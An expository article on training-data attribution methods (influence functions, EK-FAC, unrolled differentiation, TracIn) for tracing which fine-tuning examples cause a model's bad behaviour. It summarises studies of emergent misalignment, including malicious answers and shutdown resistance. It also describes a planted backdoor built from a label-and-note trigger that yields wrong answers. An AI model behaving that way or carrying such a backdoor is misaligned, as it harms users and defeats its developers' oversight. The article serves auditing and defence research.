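# Training-data attribution as an audit of fine-tuning datasets

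## What does an auditor of a fine-tuning dataset want to find out?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The statistician Frank Hampel described the best-known technique, influence functions, in 1974. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. One use for such methods is auditing. When a fine-tuned model behaves badly, an auditor who has the fine-tuning dataset wants to know which examples are responsible.

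In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, for example, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, on 5,900 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer was bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers. One user has a pan of burning oil, another wants to go scuba diving without training, and another asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. They collected ten answers to each question, and a second language model scored each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values. Before fine-tuning, the second model rated more than 95% of answers as aligned. Afterwards, about 45% scored below 3, the threshold below which Paulo and colleagues call an answer misaligned.

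Suppose an auditor has that model and those 5,900 pairs, and wants to know which pairs caused the behavior in the complaint. Reading the pairs does not help much, because all of them contain bad advice, and they are about careers while the complaint is about burning oil.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their dataset as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. After fine-tuning on this dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang and colleagues got the same result from wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and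 several other subjects. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was robbing a bank. Correct answers in the same domains did not have this effect, so the cause is the content of the answers rather than fine-tuning itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad yet uneven across evaluation questions.

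Attribution experiments often use emergent misalignment because the datasets are small enough to retrain on many times and a judge model can score the behaviour. The training text is also about something other than the behaviour being investigated, so a keyword search will not find the responsible examples. The test is somewhat artificial, though, because the experimenters wrote the data to be bad. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on natural human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

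### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pre-training sets the weights using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further using a much smaller dataset.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ for the model to reproduce. The loss measures how badly the model does at this:

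$$\ell(\theta, z) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $z$ is the example, $\theta$ is all the weights, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the answer, given what came before. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient for a small batch of examples, moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. Paulo and colleagues used batches of 16 and went through the data once, which makes about 370 such moves. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training.

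Fine-tuning often leaves most of the weights unchanged. LoRA, the method in the career-advice case, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries. At rank 32, the setting that Paulo and colleagues chose, LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices with about 262,000 entries between them. This helps the auditor, who needs to compute gradients only for the thin matrices.

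Other fine-tuning datasets are lists of comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the other. The model learns from the difference between the two answers, so an auditor who reads only the accepted ones can miss what a pair trains it to do. These datasets can be large. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) worked with the 378,341 pairs used to train OLMo 2 7B. To test a suspicion about some of the pairs, they changed the data and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint where it had originally started.

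In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The data are then prompts, outputs and scores, and an auditor can examine the outputs only if somebody kept them. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment this way in OpenAI's o3-mini by rewarding inaccurate answers, without giving the model any prewritten bad answers to copy.

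### Reading the weights and reading the data

An auditor who holds the weights can run the model on any prompt and compute the gradient of the loss on any example. But no single one of the seven billion weights records a trait such as carelessness about burning oil, because the weights act in combination and the same ones affect answers on every subject. Grosse and colleagues called it "a tall order" to explain a large model's high-level behaviour by reverse-engineering its computation in detail.

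Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later broke GPT-4o's internal activations into about 2.1 million components, compared them before and after fine-tuning, and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important was a "toxic persona" component. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This shows what changed inside the model, but not which of the 6,000 training examples caused the change. The analysis also required access to GPT-4o's internals and pre-training data, which the auditor here doesn't have.

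An auditor may want to know whether a careful reader of the dataset could have predicted the problem. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this with machine-learning researchers in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built datasets of about 150 examples that looked more or less like ordinary training data but induced some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Participants read examples and picked the side effect from a list of eight. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because many of the datasets induced several of the behaviours. A frontier language model was right in 86%, although much of its lead over the participants came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets induced.

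Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would surprise people, so their figures do not describe the average dataset. But the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. They cite Anthropic's discovery that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic's staff could presumably have read at any time, had made the model more dishonest.

### The counterfactual

If the auditor can't find the answer in the weights or the text, they can ask how the model would behave if its developer had trained it without a particular example.

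Write $D$ for the dataset, $S$ for the example or group of examples in question, and $\theta(D)$ for the weights that come out of training on $D$. Let $\varphi$ be the behaviour measure, the number whose causes the auditor wants to trace. In the career-advice case it is the share of misaligned answers. The contribution of $S$ is then

$$\varphi(\theta(D)) - \varphi(\theta(D \setminus S)),$$

the behaviour with $S$ in the data minus the behaviour without it. If the misalignment rate is 45% with a group of examples and 40% without it, the group contributed five percentage points. The contribution can also be negative. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same kind of definition, with the change in loss on a test query as the natural ground truth, and deliberately leaves open what counts as behaviour. Leaving it open is sensible in a definition, but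 an auditor has to choose, and two auditors who choose different measures may blame different examples.

The definition takes the starting model as given, so it divides responsibility among the fine-tuning examples and assigns none to pre-training, even where pre-training matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) sets out and investigates a leading account of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning amplifies representations of misaligned characters that the model acquired in pre-training. If that is right, the career advice caused the misalignment only in combination with what the model had already learned. This sense of cause is still the useful one for an audit of the fine-tuning data, but a report should not suggest that the examples would do the same to any model.

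The result of fine-tuning also depends on chance. Two training runs on identical data can end with different weights because the order of the examples and the initial values of the LoRA matrices can differ. Ye and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned on some of their datasets a second time, the side effect did not reappear at all. The contribution of $S$ therefore has to be an average over runs, and Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for every deletion they tested.

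### Why nobody retrains once per example

An auditor could in principle delete each pair in turn, retrain the model and measure the change. For the career-advice data, this would take 5,900 training runs, or 70,800 with 12 runs per pair.

Even this would probably not be enough. If the pairs contributed equally and their contributions added up to the full 45 percentage points, each would account for less than a hundredth of a point. The evaluation has 440 answers, so the smallest possible change, one answer switching from aligned to misaligned, moves the rate by almost a quarter of a point. The auditor would be looking for an effect about thirty times smaller than that, and noise between runs would make it even harder to detect.

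*LoRIF* (2026) illustrates how much training the direct approach can require. The experiment used GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, and a training set of 1,024 text sequences. It measured the effect of leaving out each of just 50 of them. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 models each missing a different one of the 50 sequences, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

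Identifying the most influential group of pairs is harder than identifying the most influential single pair. To find the fifth of the dataset that contributed most, an auditor would have to compare every possible fifth, and for 5,900 pairs the number of possible fifths has more than a thousand digits.

Attribution methods therefore estimate an influence score for each example from a model that already exists, and usually treat a group's contribution as the sum of its members' scores. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) judges methods by this assumption: the summed scores should predict what a model trained on a given subset of the data will do. But the assumption may fail. Koh and Liang's method measures the effect of giving one example very slightly more weight, and they left open how to handle removing a whole subpopulation.

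The experimenter can then check the scores by deleting the highest-scoring examples, retraining, and seeing whether the behaviour weakens more than it does after deleting an equal number at random. This removal-and-retraining test needs far fewer runs than the exhaustive version, but it can still require many. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports a test with 100 test cases, six deletion sizes and three seeds, which took 1,800 retrainings for each method compared.

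### Resemblance, cause and remedy

"Which examples are responsible for a behaviour?" can mean at least three things: which examples resemble the behaviour, which caused it, or which the developer could remove to stop it. An audit can go wrong if it answers one of these questions but reports the result as an answer to another.

Resemblance is the easiest to establish because it requires only the text and a way to compare it. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), which studies generative models and the sources of their training data, notes that visual similarity works well when a model has copied a training example directly. In other cases, similarity can suggest where an output came from but can't establish it.

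Paulo and colleagues tested how well the harmfulness of a training example predicts its contribution to misalignment. They ranked the career-advice pairs with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, and separately by influence score. Deleting the 20% with the highest influence scores reduced the misalignment rate from about 45% to about 40%. Deleting the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, and neither did deleting 20% at random. WildGuard's ranking was still somewhat informative, because a model trained only on the pairs it rated most harmful was more misaligned than one trained only on those it rated least harmful. But a harm classifier gives a text the same score regardless of which model is trained on it, while an example's contribution depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores with other models, the rankings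 agreed only in part, and for some datasets the correlation was negative.

An auditor who finds the cause of a behaviour may still have no way to fix it. In the same experiments, training on a random 5% of the pairs (295 of them) produced roughly as much misalignment as training on the full dataset. When the cause is spread across so many examples, deleting one that contributed to the behaviour can achieve very little, because many others would have had the same effect.

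The cause may also lie in another dataset. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tried to stop DPO from making a model more willing to write questionable fan fiction by filtering out the preference pairs that matched the relevant text patterns. DPO still amplified the behaviour somewhat. They then found a substantially larger cluster of such examples in the SFT data from the preceding stage. They attribute the amplification to DPO strengthening something the model had already learned, through other pairs that were only correlated with it. This does not seem to be an isolated result. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and Nanda from the same year in which filtering SFT data for safety properties often failed to remove bad behaviours.

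Developers can do more with a suspect example than delete it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) selects 1,600 examples out of 64,000 and treats the same selection in four ways: deleting the examples, doubling their weight in the loss, replacing their answers with refusals, and replacing their answers with compliant ones. This design separates the choice of examples from the choice of what to do with them, whereas a plain deletion test combines the two.

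Developers can also repair a model without knowing what caused the problem. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed the misalignment by fine-tuning it further on about 200 harmless examples. That may be enough for a developer who only wants a better-behaved model, but an auditor would still not know which of the 6,000 coding examples did the harm.

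## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example?

An influence function uses a derivative to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. Removing an example reduces its weight in the training loss from one to zero. The auditor calculates how the existing model would respond to a tiny change in that weight, and assumes that the full change would have a proportionally larger effect.

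### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training on the examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the total loss, $L(\theta) = \sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)$. Now give one example, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises

$$L(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell(\theta, z_m).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original loss, and at $\varepsilon = -1$ the example is gone. Write $\theta(\varepsilon)$ for the position of the minimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

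$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(\theta(\varepsilon), z_m) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ changes. Differentiating it at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z_m) = 0, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z_m).$$

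$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta^*$. It describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. The last step is to go from the weights to the behaviour measure $\varphi$, using the chain rule:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{d\varphi}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla \varphi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta^*, z_m).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla \ell$, with the minus sign, is the push that the example exerts on the weights. $H^{-1}$ converts the push into a movement. The same push moves the weights less in directions where the total loss curves more steeply, because the other examples hold them in place there. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the weights move 100 times as far in the second. $\nabla \varphi^\top$ then converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

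A positive score means more weight on the example would raise $\varphi$. The predicted effect of deletion is minus the score, so the score estimates the example's contribution as defined earlier. Some papers use the average loss instead of the total, which multiplies every score by the same number and does not affect the ranking.

### A model with one weight

Take a model that consists of a single number $\theta$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ on a data point $x$, and fit it to the data 0, 0, 0, 4. The total loss is smallest at the mean, so $\theta = 1$. Each data point contributes a second derivative of 1, so $H = 4$. The gradient of the loss on the last data point is $1 - 4 = -3$. If the behaviour measure is $\theta$ itself, then $\nabla\varphi = 1$ and the influence of the 4 is

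$$-1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-3) = 0.75.$$

The predicted change in $\theta$ from deleting the 4 is −0.75. Retraining on 0, 0, 0 gives $\theta = 0$, an actual change of −1.

This model is simple enough that we can calculate the minimum exactly for any weight on the 4. With extra weight $\varepsilon$, the minimum is at $\theta(\varepsilon) = 4(1+\varepsilon)/(4+\varepsilon)$. The slope of this curve is 0.75 at $\varepsilon = 0$ and rises to 1.33 at $\varepsilon = -1$, where the 4 is removed. As the 4 loses weight, $\theta$ moves away from it, which increases its pull from 3 to 4. The total curvature also falls from 4 to 3, because the 4 no longer contributes to it. Influence functions use the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ for the whole distance, so here they underestimate the change.

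The error doesn't affect the ranking here, so it doesn't matter to an auditor who only needs that. The formula predicts that deleting one of the zeros will change $\theta$ by +0.25, and the actual change is +0.33. This prediction and the one for deleting the 4 are both three-quarters of the true change, so their order is preserved. The error is also tiny when one example is a small part of the data. With 3,999 zeros and a single 4, the prediction is off by one part in 4,000.

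The error returns when the auditor deletes a large group. With 3,000 zeros and 1,000 fours, the scores of the fours add up to 0.75, but deleting them all changes $\theta$ by −1, as in the small example. Removal tests on fine-tuning data often delete groups of this size. For example, Paulo and colleagues deleted a fifth of the career-advice pairs.

### EK-FAC

For language models, $H^{-1}$ is hard to compute because $H$ is so large. A model with seven billion weights has an $H$ with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. LoRA reduces the number of trained weights, but even the roughly 262,000 it adds to one large matrix have a Hessian with 69 billion entries. Koh and Liang (2017) used iterative methods that find the product of $H^{-1}$ and a vector without writing $H$ down. Grosse and colleagues note that these methods can need thousands of steps, each taking about as much computation as a gradient,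 and that before their own work, the largest models to which influence functions had been applied had 300 million weights.

They got to 52 billion with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable through a series of simplifications.

EK-FAC starts by replacing $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. $G$ never has negative curvature for the usual losses, whereas the true Hessian of a neural network often does. It then handles each layer separately, ignoring the curvature terms that link weights in different layers.

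The largest reduction in size comes within each layer. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's input activations and the gradient with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC treats these vectors as statistically independent, so the layer's curvature factors into two much smaller matrices, one for each vector. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full block of $G$ would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors have fewer than 17 million each. The factors give a set of directions, and the "eigenvalue correction" measures the curvature along each direction from actual gradients, without assuming independence. Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by the curvature along each direction.

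In the experiments of Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the traditional iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. They analysed only the multilayer perceptron weights, not the attention layers, and traced behaviour to pre-training data. A follow-up, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), tested the effect of excluding the attention layers, using a model with about 1.6 million weights. The accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523. The paper calls this a modest loss, but results from a model this small are weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

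### Damping

In practice nobody inverts $G$ as it stands. Some directions have almost no curvature, and dividing by a curvature of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000, so that a few flat directions can dominate the score. The standard remedy is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. *Usable XAI* (2024), which tried EK-FAC on open models with up to 13 billion weights, writes the damped formula as a sum over layers. In the notation used here, it is

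$$-\sum_l \nabla_l \varphi^\top (G_l + \lambda_l I)^{-1} \nabla_l \ell,$$

where $l$ labels the layer and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product of the first two factors is the same for every training example, so the auditor computes it once per behaviour measure.

Damping looks like a numerical trick, but *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* gives a reason for it. Training takes a limited number of steps, and in a flat direction it stops long before it reaches the minimum. An example therefore cannot have moved the weights as far as $H^{-1}$ implies. For $K$ steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, and with curvature $\sigma$ measured on the average loss, the correct multiplier is approximately

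$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

The damped version, $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, behaves much the same way. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$ steps, $\lambda$ is 0.1. In a direction with curvature 10, all three expressions give about 0.1. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the undamped inverse gives 1,000, while the correct multiplier is 9.95 and the damped version gives 9.90.

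### Assumptions that fine-tuning breaks

The derivation assumed that the total loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, so the path that training took does not matter. Neither assumption holds for a typical fine-tuned language model. A neural network has many sets of weights with similarly low loss, and the path can affect which one training ends near. Paulo and colleagues trained for one pass through their data, with a learning rate that fell to zero, so their training stopped when the scheduled steps ran out, whether or not it had reached a minimum.

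The order of examples can matter a great deal in a single pass. Suppose we start with $\theta = 0$ and visit the earlier numbers 0, 0, 0, 4 one at a time, each time moving $\theta$ halfway to the number. If the 4 comes last, $\theta$ ends at 2. If it comes first, the three zeros pull $\theta$ back to 0.25. Without the 4, $\theta$ stays at 0, so the 4 contributed 2 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The influence formula, evaluated where each run ended, gives 0.5 and 0.94. Both estimates are wrong, and the larger one is for the run where the 4 contributed less.

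A similar problem arises when a developer trains in stages, for example SFT followed by DPO. The formula doesn't account for the stage at which an example appeared. An auditor who pools both datasets has to assume that the final weights are optimal for the combined data, although the second stage may have reversed some of what the model learned in the first.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, compared a model that satisfies the assumptions with one that does not. The first was a logistic regression for classifying pictures of clothing, whose loss has a unique minimum that they could compute almost exactly. They ranked training examples by the effect of removing each one, then by the effect of adding a very small amount of weight to each one. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.98,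 and it fell to 0.77 as the added weight grew. They then repeated the comparison on a small neural network for classifying photographs, re-optimising locally after each change. This time $\tau$ was −0.05 at one weight and 0.06 at another, so the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

Grosse and colleagues accepted that influence functions poorly match the results of retraining neural networks. They instead interpreted the scores as approximating the "proximal Bregman response function", which describes how the weights would shift if the example's loss counted for slightly more or less, while penalties kept both the weights and the model's outputs close to their current values. This quantity is well defined, and they tested EK-FAC against it. But they left open how well it captures what happens in training, which an auditor wants to know.

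### Differentiating through the training run

The alternative, called unrolling, is to differentiate the training run itself, without assuming that it reached a minimum. Each training step computes the next weights from the current ones. If an example shifts the weights by a small amount $\delta$ at step $k$, then after the next step the shift is $(I - \eta H_k)\delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_k$ is the Hessian for that step's batch. Multiplying by the matching factor for each later step gives the example's effect on the final weights.

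In the four-number example, suppose gradient descent on the average loss starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and stops after ten steps, when $\theta$ has reached 0.65. Without the 4, $\theta$ would have stayed at 0, so the true effect of deletion is −0.65. The ordinary influence formula predicts −0.84 because it assumes that training has converged. The derivative through the ten steps predicts −0.59, which is much closer but still not exact because it is a straight-line extrapolation.

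Plain unrolling needs the weights from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reported in 2024 that the largest model fully unrolled so far had 300,000 weights. The paper introduced SOURCE, an approximation that takes less compute. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each. The paper's experiments used six checkpoints and three segments. With one segment, SOURCE reduces to roughly the damped influence function, which is where the explanation of damping comes from. In a test that stopped training after three passes through deliberately corrupted data, SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that compares gradients at several checkpoints.

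*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of $\varphi$ with respect to every example's weight, rather than approximating it. The method starts from the gradient of $\varphi$ at the final model weights and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it loads the training state and the batch, records how much each example in the batch affected $\varphi$ through that step, and carries the sensitivity back to the previous step. It keeps memory use small by saving only some states and recomputing the others.

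This only makes sense if the random choices in training stay fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore estimate how one particular model would have turned out with different data, given the same initial weights and order of examples. An auditor who wants the average effect over many runs, as in the earlier definition of contribution, can repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the results.

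Researchers tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA on instruction data. They deleted random 1% subsets of the data, retrained, and compared the actual losses on test questions with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.97 for MAGIC, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. This test is harder for those two methods than the career-advice experiment, where EK-FAC scores were of some use, because random 1% subsets differ very little from one another and the target was the result of a single run. Still, the result shows how much accuracy the usual approximations lose.

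MAGIC's predictions got worse as the deleted share rose towards 20%, because even an exact slope gives only a linear approximation of the effect of deletion. Ilyas and Engstrom tested only random deletions, though an auditor would be more interested in removing the top-ranked examples. The method also needs the full training recipe and enough saved states to replay the run, so an auditor who has only the dataset and the final model can't use it.

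Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights must not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and adapting them takes work. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies MAGIC while a model is acquiring a capability, finds that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe, and that over a full run, the sensitivity MAGIC carries backwards can grow until it overflows.

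MAGIC calculates scores for one behaviour measure at a time, and each measure takes several times as much compute as the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the scores for many measures at once. Other researchers have kept the classical formula and tried to compute it more accurately. One example, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), acknowledges that influence functions may work poorly on models that have not converged.

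### Choosing the behaviour measure

All these methods need $\nabla\varphi$, so $\varphi$ has to change smoothly with the weights. A count of answers that a judge model scored below 3 doesn't change smoothly, so the auditor has to replace it with a differentiable quantity, which may not track the behaviour in the complaint.

The simplest choice of $\varphi$ is the log-probability of one bad answer that the model gave, such as its advice on the pan of burning oil. This is the loss on that answer with its sign reversed. High-scoring training examples are then those that made this exact answer more likely. But an example can score highly because it taught the model to write in English, give advice, mention a kitchen, or use a similar length and tone, without having made the model careless.

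Averaging over many bad answers removes details peculiar to each one, such as the kitchen, but not features they all share, such as being written in English and giving advice.

Paulo and colleagues dealt with this by contrasting bad answers with good ones. They took ten of the misaligned model's judged answers to each evaluation question, subtracted the question's mean score from each answer's score and used the differences as weights. Apart from scaling, and with the sign chosen so that a higher value means more misalignment, the measure is

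$$\varphi(\theta) = \sum_q \sum_{j=1}^{10} (\bar{s}_q - s_{qj}) \log p_\theta(y_{qj} \mid x_q),$$

where $y_{qj}$ is the $j$-th answer to question $x_q$, $s_{qj}$ is its alignment score and $\bar{s}_q$ is the mean score for that question. If three answers score 1, 4 and 7, their weights are +3, 0 and −3. The weights for each question add up to zero, so a training example that makes all ten answers more likely by the same factor gets no credit for it.

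This measure is closely related to the complaint because its gradient is proportional to the estimate that reinforcement learning uses for how the expected judge score changes with the model's weights. It requires the model to give both good and bad answers to the same question. If all ten answers get the same score, each answer is given a weight of zero and the question contributes nothing.

The scores could also overfit to the evaluation questions. Paulo and colleagues built the measure from half of the questions, evaluated the retrained models on all of them, and found the same pattern.

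### How the measure changes the ranking

Li and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from differences in what they estimate, not from errors in estimating it. In their clothing classifier they could compute the effects exactly, so any disagreement had to come from differences in what was estimated. When they changed only the behaviour measure, from the loss for a test image to the raw score (the logit) for the correct class, the two rankings of examples had a Kendall's $\tau$ of just 0.41. Changing the assumed training process mattered even more. The ranking by the effect of a single gradient step, the basis of gradient-similarity methods, and the ranking by the inverse-Hessian formula had a $\tau$ of 0.043.

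They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about eight billion weights, on 5,000 questions from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions with multiple-choice answers and explanations. They left 4,000 examples clean. They gave 500 a wrong answer with the original explanation, and the other 500 the right answer with an explanation from a different question. They scored the examples with four gradient-based methods, none of them EK-FAC, and paired each method with several behaviour measures.

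The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every corrupted example of the relevant kind ranks above all other examples and about 0.1 for a random ranking. For finding wrong answers, measures based only on the answer letter scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13, barely better than chance. For finding wrong explanations, the explanation loss worked better. The simplest gradient-similarity method scored 0.596 with it, compared with 0.242 for a measure of how far the answer letter was ahead of its closest rival.

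The model and the data were the same throughout. An auditor who used the loss on the whole response, a common default, would have had trouble finding the wrong answers, probably because a single answer letter has little effect on an average over a long explanation.

In a second experiment Li and colleagues planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. They labelled some questions "Review Set" and others "Practice Set", and added a note about a "calibration protocol" to some of each. In 500 examples that had both the Review Set label and the note, the answer was wrong. In another 500, the note appeared with the Practice Set label and the answer was right. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions with the harmful combination. Li and colleagues then deleted the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained. The results for TracIn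 were:

| Behaviour measure | Poisoned examples among the 500 deleted | Planted wrong answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 11% | 80% |
| Loss on the whole response | 50% | 56% |
| Lead of the answer letter over its closest rival | 75% | 5% |
| Logit of the answer letter | 84% | 5% |

Deleting exactly the 500 poisoned examples also brought the rate down to 5%, so the two measures based on the answer letter worked as well as knowing which examples were poisoned. The 56% figure is an average over three runs with very different results. Even with the same answer-letter logit, the other three methods found only about a fifth of the poisoned examples, and deleting the examples they selected left the backdoor almost intact.

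The prompt affects the results as much as the formula does. When Li and colleagues computed the TracIn scores from questions without the note, still using the wrong answer as the target, the area under the curve fell from 0.87 to 0.31. When they kept the note but used the correct answer as the target, it fell to 0.06. An auditor who receives a complaint about a model's behaviour therefore needs both the bad output and the conditions under which it occurred.

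The best measure depended on the method. When Li and colleagues looked for wrong labels in an image dataset, TracIn did much better with the logit (0.60) than with the loss (0.35). An inverse-Hessian influence function did better with the loss (0.54) than with the logit (0.42), and best with the lead over the closest rival class (0.59). Li and colleagues recommend trying several measures and, where possible, checking the selected examples by intervening on the data.

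The ScienceQA experiments also had an advantage that many audits lack, because the unwanted behaviour could be identified from a single letter. No single token makes an answer about burning oil misaligned, so the auditor has to have a judge assess whole answers. Any mistakes the judge makes will affect the ranking.

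## What do gradient-similarity methods compute, and what do they leave out?

TracIn, which found 84% of the poisoned examples in Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment, compares gradients directly, without using the Hessian. When a model trains on an example, the example's gradient sets the direction in which the weights move. If moving that way also strengthens the unwanted behaviour, the example gets a high score.

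Consider a single training step at learning rate $\eta$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss on the training example, so that the step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$. If the step is small, the behaviour measure changes by about

$$\varphi(\theta - \eta g) - \varphi(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla\varphi^\top g = \eta\, t^\top g,$$

where $t = -\nabla\varphi$ is the target gradient. If $\varphi$ is the log-probability of a bad answer, $t$ is the gradient of the loss on that answer. The auditor then computes the same kind of gradient for the bad answer and for each training example, and takes their dot product.

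In this notation, the influence formula is $t^\top H^{-1} g$. Replacing $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix gives $t^\top g$, so a gradient-similarity score is an influence score that treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. This removes the most compute-intensive part of the calculation, but it can change which examples rank highest.

### Two examples and one target

Suppose a model has two weights and the target gradient is $(1, 1)$. Training example A has gradient $(10, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(1, 1)$. Training on B moves the weights in exactly the direction that strengthens the behaviour. Training on A moves the first weight ten times as far and leaves the second unchanged.

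| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 1 |
| Curvature correction, $H = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| Curvature correction, $H = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$ | 10 | 1.01 |

The dot product ranks A first because A's gradient is large. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so only direction counts and B comes first. The correction with $H = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ also ranks B first, because the other training data strongly constrain the first weight and A's large gradient barely changes it.

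With the curvatures swapped, the curvature along A's gradient is low, so A ranks first again. The cosines are still 0.71 for A and 1 for B, because they depend only on the gradients. Normalizing gradients therefore can't replace the Hessian correction, even though the two sometimes give the same ranking.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. The paper starts from an ideal version, which adds up how much the loss on a test example falls each time the model trains on a given training example. The scores for all training examples sum to the total fall in loss on that test example. But the ideal version needs the test example before training starts, and an auditor learns about bad behaviour afterwards.

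The practical version replaces each measured fall with a dot product and uses saved checkpoints in place of a full replay of training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_k \eta_k\, t_k^\top g_k.$$

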